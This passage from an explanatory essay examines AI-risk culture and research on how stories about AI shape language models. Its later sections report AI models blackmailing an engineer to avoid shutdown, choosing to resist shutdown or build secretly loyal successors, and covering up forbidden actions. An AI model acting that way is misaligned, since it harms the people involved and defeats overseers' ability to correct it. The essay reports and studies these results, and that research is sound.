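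Leverage Research tried to develop a complete theory of human psychology. Its researchers questioned one another for hours about their hidden motives. Some began using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and over time many came to think the occult had real power. Rival factions eventually used occult rituals against each other. The researchers lived together, dated one another and relied on the organisation for food, housing and therapy, so they had few outsiders to check their impressions with.

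Scholars of abusive groups often treat the groups' beliefs as secondary to isolation and manipulation, but most of Brennan's interviewees said that beliefs had been the main cause. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever an argument implies, and is dangerous when the argument is wrong. In the cases Brennan describes, people mostly acted on ideas about psychology or decision theory, while fear of AI made everything seem urgent. Someone who believes that humanity is about to die, and that depression is keeping them from helping, may accept almost any promised cure.

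The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists, are the extreme case. Brennan connects them with six violent deaths and attributes the violence to an obscure version of decision theory under which members should always escalate when threatened. News reports have named only about a dozen members or associates, so the group is very weak evidence about the thousands of people who worry about AI.

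Brennan also describes groups that shared the concern about AI and turned out well. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, a shared house for young rationalists. He got out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He recovered, and now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health. Brennan found that groups did better when they had outside goals, such as writing software or publishing papers, and worse when members spent their days analysing one another. Even at Leverage, people who worked on practical projects such as a cryptocurrency tended to do better.

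These contrasts suggest that belief in an AI catastrophe is not enough to make a group abusive, but they can't show whether it raises the risk. To find out, researchers would need to count all the groups with this belief, including the uneventful ones, and compare them with similar groups without it. Suppose there had been 200 small rationalist groups and six had gone badly wrong, a rate of 3 percent. If the rate were the same among the Bay Area's communes, start-ups and meditation circles, the belief would have made no visible difference; if it were only 0.5 percent, the gap would need explaining, though the cause might be the vulnerable young people rationalist groups attract. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", but nobody has made the counts needed to check.

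### Bets, prizes and published doubts

Some people in the community, such as Hubinger and Shlegeris, have attached probabilities and time periods to their fears, which makes their claims harder to treat as prophecy. Outsiders don't always find this convincing. Wennerberg accepts that they are sincere but finds it very strange to discuss extinction in careful paragraphs, and finds protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates more relatable, though "a little bit mad". No tone would satisfy a listener who thought calm people didn't really believe the warning and frightened people were mad, and tone is poor evidence about the risk anyway.

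A bet on extinction needs an unusual design because nobody could collect the winnings. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts that AI will end the world, paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance. If the world is still here on January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Because the bet is also a loan, it is hard to infer from it how likely Yudkowsky thinks doom is. At 5 percent interest a year, $100 would grow to about $189 in thirteen years, so a borrower willing to pay that rate should accept the bet if he puts the risk of doom above about 6 percent. A borrower willing to pay only 2 percent would have to put the risk above 35 percent. The bet does set a date on which Yudkowsky can lose, which his book with Soares does not.

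Funders have also paid for counterarguments. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities for AI catastrophe and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change them substantially. The fund closed when FTX collapsed that autumn. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, then ran a smaller contest and in 2023 divided $225,000 among six essays. One first prize went to an essay arguing from market prices that investors do not expect transformative AI soon, and another to a critique of the claim that human evolution shows how AI will escape control. A runner-up put the chance that AI would turn deceptive by default below 1 percent.

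Few failed-prophecy groups would have paid for essays like these, but a prize for a good argument does not show that the judges changed their estimates. Ahmed and colleagues count prize competitions among the activities that hold the community together. A contest can do that while also inviting criticism, because entrants have to learn the funder's vocabulary and accept its framing of the question.

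In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer from the AI safety community asked others in the field whether their preferred research could backfire and what big mistakes the community had made or was making. Participants had to answer from their own understanding as far as possible, rather than defer to others. However, people who agree to such an interview may be more self-critical than the rest of the community.

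### Hope and ritual at AI companies

The clearest reports of ritual come from OpenAI, where Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, led one ritual expressing hope about advanced AI and another against its dangers. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), an article in The Atlantic, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that he led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a 2022 holiday party. The phrase became popular enough for staff to make an emoji of it. At a meeting of the company's leaders, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy representing an AI whose aims did not match human ones.

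Many kinds of companies hold pep rallies, and a chant at a party may have been partly a joke. These stories reached reporters because they were odd, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary working day is like. To show that ritual affected judgment, an observer would need to find that employees who took part became more confident about AGI without new evidence, or less willing to say that a project was failing.

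Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, went further and founded a church called Way of the Future. Its papers, which Wired reported on in 2017, called for the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. Levandowski argued that people would have no better word than "god" for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He wanted people to hand over control to the machine peacefully, and hoped it would treat them kindly if they had welcomed it. The church closed by the end of 2020 and gave its remaining funds, about $175,000, to a civil rights organisation. In 2023 Levandowski told Bloomberg that he was reviving it and that a couple of thousand people were involved. The church is the clearest example of an AI religion, but it has had little visible influence on AI companies or on forecasts.

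Hopeful stories told by people who worry about AI can also have a religious tone. Wennerberg points to a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which people develop AI slowly until 2040, then hold an "End Of The World Party" on the night they hand over to superintelligence. Wennerberg sees the same longing for a final event in this ending as in the one where AI kills everyone, and notes that the project gave much less space to a future in which nobody builds superintelligence. The project says it did so because such a future is unrealistic. Readers can test that reason by asking what evidence would make a lasting ban seem realistic.

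### Who enters the field

People who already find the arguments for AI risk convincing are the most likely to become AI safety researchers, so these researchers' opinions are not a fair sample of what informed people think. The same is true in other fields, since few people become theologians without first taking religion seriously. Recruiting strengthens the effect. *Now what?*, a post on LessWrong, describes what it calls the community's "pyramid scheme argument", which holds that members can multiply their impact by recruiting others. The post objects that if everyone followed this reasoning, nobody would be left to do the research.

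*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the other side of selection: how well AI experts know the arguments they reject. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 answers. One question concerned instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Of those who answered, 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it fairly well or well.

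People who knew more about it were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The difference was clearer for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew that subject, 15 percent thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 percent of those who knew it less well.

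Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be right, since people who study a real danger usually become more worried about it. But people who are already worried also read more about it, and members of a community learn its vocabulary along with its beliefs. People who believe an idea often know more about it than those who don't, whether or not it is true. Christians know more about the doctrine of the Trinity than atheists do, and biologists know more about natural selection than creationists do.

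The sceptics were not simply ignorant of AI. The safety researchers were slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine-learning concepts, but they made up only 9.3 percent of the sample. Their average scores on the belief questions are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. Field had recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the survey.

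The survey also included a small experiment. Each participant read one of four texts, including a dramatic account of near-future AI by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed opinions. One reader complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people remained by that stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but there was no sign that one vivid story easily sways people who work on AI. Most respondents already took the subject seriously, with 77 percent agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent thought such risks were overstated.

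### Who pays, and what companies gain

A few rich donors fund much of the work on AI risk. Cremer and Kemp list Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, and Open Philanthropy's founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had made $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has put more than $205 million into preparing for transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

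A researcher whose salary depends on such a donor has a reason to keep finding AI dangerous, though one who mainly wanted money would usually do better building AI than warning about it. Concentrated funding matters more through its effect on which ideas survive. When one donor dominates, researchers may all make the same mistake, even if everyone involved is honest. If ten donors each backed a different view of the risk, a mistaken view would lose some support when it failed.

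Companies can profit from either narrative. Salvation narratives attract investors and customers, and give governments a reason not to interfere. Critics such as the writer Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, think catastrophe narratives also serve as advertising, because they make the product seem powerful. Transformer calls one version of this "safety-washing", in which executives warn of terrible dangers, then present their own company as the responsible one that has to build the technology first.

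Reports from inside OpenAI complicate the theory that extinction warnings are advertising. A former employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked research papers for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be had to clear "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. A company would have less reason to hold back extinction warnings if they were simply good marketing. The theory and the reports can both be true, since an executive may gain from vague talk of enormous future power, while a paper on a particular fault in a current product only harms the company. These are the memories of people who have left one company, and nobody has compared the papers it approved with those it blocked.

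### Amodei's warning and Coxon's resignation

Some of the strongest warnings against religious thinking have come from insiders. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. He asked readers to avoid "doomerism", which he used to mean both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. He complained that some of the least sensible voices had won the most attention in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He expected a backlash, and thought one had come by 2025. He had already warned against treating the benefits of AI in religious terms in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024.

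Amodei's main objection was that pessimists mistake a vague argument for proof. They argue that training an AI on many kinds of tasks will teach it to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei replied that AI developers have often seen "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. He still took the danger seriously, because models already behave in strange ways that their makers did not intend, and some of this behavior could be destructive in a more capable system.

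UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* observed that Amodei presents himself as the adult in the room, between doomsday prophets and reckless accelerationists. That position serves his interests as someone who sells AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found Amodei's remedies more valuable than his warnings. Amodei also called the arrival of powerful AI an "inevitable" rite of passage, which sounds fatalistic given that he helps decide how fast it arrives. When he wrote that people who don't build AI every day are badly calibrated about such arguments, he was partly asking readers to trust him because of his standing.

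People who build AI every day soon disagreed in public. Coxon, a 27-year-old who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic that September and posted that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, agreed. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable". The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks.

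Ball found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off the panic, and cited the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented how the news coverage was constructing expertise. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) argued that apocalyptic fear belongs mainly to elites, as it did in Anglo-Saxon England, and noted that Britons had not yet named AI when pollsters asked about the country's main issues. Robbins also doubted the sincerity of British politicians who had called for a ban on superintelligence. He argued that if they expected extinction, they should support air strikes on rogue data centres, as Yudkowsky had in 2023. But a person can believe in the danger and still think that air strikes would make it worse.

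Giving up a job at a leading AI company is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but weaker evidence that the danger is real. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of quitting in public alarm even if the alarm is groundless. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is about 95 percent. If real danger made each employee five times as likely to quit, that chance would rise to almost 100 percent, so the fact that at least one person resigned would favour real danger by only about 1.05 to 1. Fifteen resignations in one year would be much stronger evidence, because groundless alarm would produce only about three on average.

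Hubinger's reply is harder to explain away because he embarrasses his own employer by saying it has no plan yet. Anthropic itself acknowledged that it had no clear plan for controlling superintelligent AI, according to The Straits Times.

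## When a story about AI changes what AI does

Text about how AI behaves can change the behaviour of language models trained on it. In the most direct experiment, descriptions of well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than descriptions of badly behaved AI. Other experiments suggest that later training can remove these effects. Stories may also influence the people who decide what to build, but the evidence for that comes mostly from founders and investors themselves.

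### Predictions that change the outcome

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton named false beliefs that become true because people act on them. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination, as Michael Biggs notes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). White trade unionists, for instance, kept Black workers out of unions because they thought of them as strikebreakers, which left some of those workers little choice but to break strikes. Merton warned that people who start such a process will cite the result as proof that they were right.

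Self-fulfilling forecasts make calibration a less useful test. Suppose a newspaper gives sound banks a 2 percent chance of failing within a year. Few depositors worry, and 2 percent of the banks fail. If the newspaper had said 90 percent, depositors might have panicked and caused 90 percent to fail. Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but only the first shows how often sound banks fail when depositors don't panic.

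The opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a self-defeating one, which Merton called suicidal. Suppose an engineer estimates that a machine has a 40 percent chance of failing if nobody repairs it and a 5 percent chance if someone does. The owner repairs it, and it works. That result tests only the 5 percent estimate, so it proves neither that the engineer's warning was false nor that the machine needed repair. Testing the 40 percent estimate requires similar machines that nobody repaired.

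The year-2000 computer bug allows a rough comparison of this kind. The flaw was real, and in the 1990s some shops' payment systems were already failing on cards that expired in 2000. After the huge repair effort that Hughes described, the new year began with few serious failures. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and some other countries spent far less than the United States and Britain and also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs answer that these countries relied less on computers and used imported software that others had already fixed.

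Suppose a country that prepared little had a 30 percent chance of avoiding serious failures if the warnings were accurate, and a 90 percent chance if they were exaggerated. One such country avoiding serious failures would then favour exaggeration by 3 to 1. A well-prepared country would probably have avoided them either way, so its success is almost no evidence about the danger. The defenders are in effect arguing that the 30 percent should be higher, which would make the low-spending countries weaker evidence. Those countries also used much of the same imported software, so they aren't independent tests.

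Researchers can test how stories affect an AI model by training one model on a set of stories and a second model without them. They can't test how warnings about superintelligence affect humanity this way, because they have no second humanity that ignored the warnings to compare with ours.

### Models that learned from different stories

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. The collection includes news reports, research papers and novels about AI, from which a model may learn how an AI is likely to behave. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a model that learned facts about an imaginary AI assistant and could then act like that assistant without having seen any examples of the behaviour. The paper warns that text about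 "AI doom" could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in the same way, and suggests filtering it out of the training data.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training language models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. The models were small by current standards, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with text about villainous machines such as HAL 9000. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus many AI-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of their training data. AIs misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's. The documents included science fiction and film plots, as well as imitation research papers, lectures and news articles.

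The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered the AI some advantage, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios based on texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's goals. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether any effect carried over to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

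| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out scenarios. This is strong evidence that descriptions of AI can change how a model answers such questions. But each covered scenario had about 2,800 matching documents, so the fall from 45 to 9 percent on those scenarios is partly like a student doing well after studying the exam questions. The fall from 40 to 6 percent on the held-out scenarios is more impressive, although the same AI wrote both sets of scenarios and both used the same two-choice format.

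The evidence that stories of bad AI cause bad behaviour is weaker. A model that picked answers at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the added documents moved the model from slightly better than random to about random. They had no effect on the held-out scenarios. Removing text about AI improved the answers to both sets, but the filter removed neutral and hopeful discussion as well as frightening discussion. The improvement shows that something in the ordinary text about AI made the answers worse, but it doesn't show that catastrophe stories were responsible.

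The results changed after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same training as assistants, using example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to steer away from it. But when they added the documents about misbehaving AI only towards the end of the first stage of training, the harm lasted through the later training.

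In many of the useful documents, an AI considers a harmful action, explains what is wrong with it and chooses something else. A model that has never read about AI deception may not have learned a clear pattern of rejecting it. When the researchers added the good examples, the results were about the same whether or not they also filtered out ordinary discussion of AI. This weakens the case for asking people to stop publishing warnings, since adding good examples apparently works without deleting the bad ones.

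The experiment has other limits. The researchers trained each version once, using about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so they could not see how much the results would vary between identical training runs. Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools. The documents also didn't protect the models from a known problem in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing unsafe code, makes a model behave badly in general.

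### Anthropic's stories about good AI

Anthropic has tried something similar on much more capable models. In tests it published in 2025, AI models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. In one case, the model found evidence of an affair in the engineer's emails and threatened to reveal it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model continued the scenario as if it were a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned in its first stage of training about AI characters, many of them from science fiction.

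Their evidence comes from changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, which suggests that its safety training had become tied to one character. But it also misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

To change what the model had learned about AI, Kutasov and colleagues trained it on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on fictional stories about AIs that followed it. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. About 12,000 of the stories showed AI characters with good "mental health", who set sensible boundaries or stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. None of these 12,000 stories was specifically about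 blackmail, and many described ordinary trouble with users, so the model had not simply memorised the right answer to the test.

Examples of good behaviour seem to have worked better when they included the AI's reasons. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. So stories are one of several ways to change an AI's behaviour, and probably not the most efficient.

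In a post on X that May, Anthropic went further and traced the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, Vermes (2026) objected that a company whose purpose is to avoid such behaviour was blaming the rest of humanity for it. The evidence only partly supports Anthropic. Good stories reduced the blackmail, but that does not prove that stories about evil AI caused it. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a model of Claude's size without the text about evil AI, as Tice and colleagues did with a small one, and see whether it still resorted to blackmail.

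If text about evil AI did cause the blackmail, that would also change what we can infer from it about the danger. If models resist shutdown because of instrumental convergence, since staying on helps with almost any goal, a model that had never read about rogue AI might still learn to resist. If the behaviour comes from stories, developers can fix it fairly easily, but until they do it would still be dangerous, because the blackmail harms the engineer whatever its cause.

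### How long the effect lasts

Anthropic found that the benefits lasted when it trained a smaller Claude model further with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn a reward. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models could adopt different values after identical later training, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand.

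OpenAI had less success with the approach Tice and colleagues used. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), its researchers describe training a model similar to o4-mini on fictional scenarios about AI. The scenarios with misbehaving AIs made the model behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason through problems. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) adds that OpenAI found no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

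Baines and colleagues tried to find out what makes the effect fail. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and gave a model a large collection of documents describing AI dispatchers that followed a charter of fairness rules instead of hiring the cheapest crew. They then trained the model on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive. When the fair and cheapest choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

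The researchers repeated the experiment but changed 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, so that the AI in them chose the cheapest crew although the charter favoured another. The model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so what it wrote about its values was a poor guide to what it did.

The effect also carried over only partly to rules that appeared in the documents but not in the examples. With the documents, one model went from following those rules 19 percent of the time to 53 percent, and another from 26 to 37 percent. The invented world was simple, the researchers ran most versions only once, and AI companies may have better methods that they have not published. Even so, the results suggest that stories influence a model most when later training leaves its motive unspecified, and little when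 even a few examples contradict them.

In December, Jack Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful view from inside Anthropic, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, than the company's findings in May. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also noted that Claude and other AI systems had by then attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because a method can work on scenarios it was not designed for and still fail in many others. The attacks also do not show that the stories were useless, since nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without the stories.

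None of these experiments tested salvation narratives. The AIs in the helpful documents accept correction and turn down power, while those in salvation narratives end disease or death. Training on stories of a benevolent superintelligence that takes charge of the world might make a model kinder, or it might teach the model that a good AI takes charge.

The warning about doom text may turn out to be self-defeating. In 2025, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in an essay that text about misaligned AI could make models misaligned. Tice and colleagues say his essay was one of several that strongly influenced their work, and the warning led them to look for a remedy. If AI companies adopt that remedy and their models behave well, Turner's prediction will look false for the same reason as the engineer's.

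### Talk of a race

People also respond to stories about AI, and their decisions affect which systems exist and how carefully companies test them. In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. Rivals who believe in the race may stop cooperating and become less cautious, which could start a real one. The winner of a real race might also gain dangerous power over everyone else. Both salvation and catastrophe narratives can support talk of a race, since a technology that will cure all disease or destroy all enemies seems too important to leave to a rival.

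A simple example shows how talk alone could start a race. Suppose two companies each gain 10 points if both are careful and 6 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 8 and the careful one gets nothing. A company that thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to be careful expects 8 points from being careful and 7.6 from rushing, so it is careful. If speeches about a race lower that estimate to 70 percent, it expects 7 points from being careful and 7.4 from rushing, so it rushes. Its rival has heard the same speeches and rushes too, and both can cite the resulting race as evidence that the speeches were right.

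The result depends on the payoffs. If rushing alone earned 12 points instead of 8, each company would do better by rushing, whatever it believed about the other, and gentler language would not change that. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh reasoned about what race talk could do but did not measure how much it had done. Anyone who blames the present competition on rhetoric has to show that the companies would otherwise have preferred to go slowly together.

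### Whether the stories brought in money and talent

The best evidence that stories helped speed up AI is the history of three companies. DeepMind's founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute and mainly about hopes and fears for superintelligence. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Jaan Tallinn, a longtime funder of AI safety work, invested early in DeepMind and led the first large investment in Anthropic.

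In 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky, the most famous pessimist, had possibly done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was well placed to know about OpenAI, but he was also teasing an opponent, and it suits a company head to suggest that even critics have helped the work along.

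These cases are also a biased sample. We often hear about people who read warnings about AI and founded a company, but rarely about those who read the same warnings and chose another career. Some people, including Coxon, have left because of the danger. Nobody has published a fair count, which would compare how many people the stories drew into building AI with how many they drew into safety research or kept away altogether.

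Investors also had reasons to invest that did not depend on either story. In 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large technology companies began hiring researchers who could build such systems. More recently, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. Stories of salvation or catastrophe may have persuaded some early backers when there was little revenue, but they are much less likely to explain most of the later investment.

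The founders' accounts therefore support only the claim that fear and hope influenced who started these companies and when. Whether warning of a race also caused it depends on what Google and others would have done without OpenAI. If they would have built similar systems a year or two later, the warnings affected when the systems were built and who built them more than they affected the outcome.
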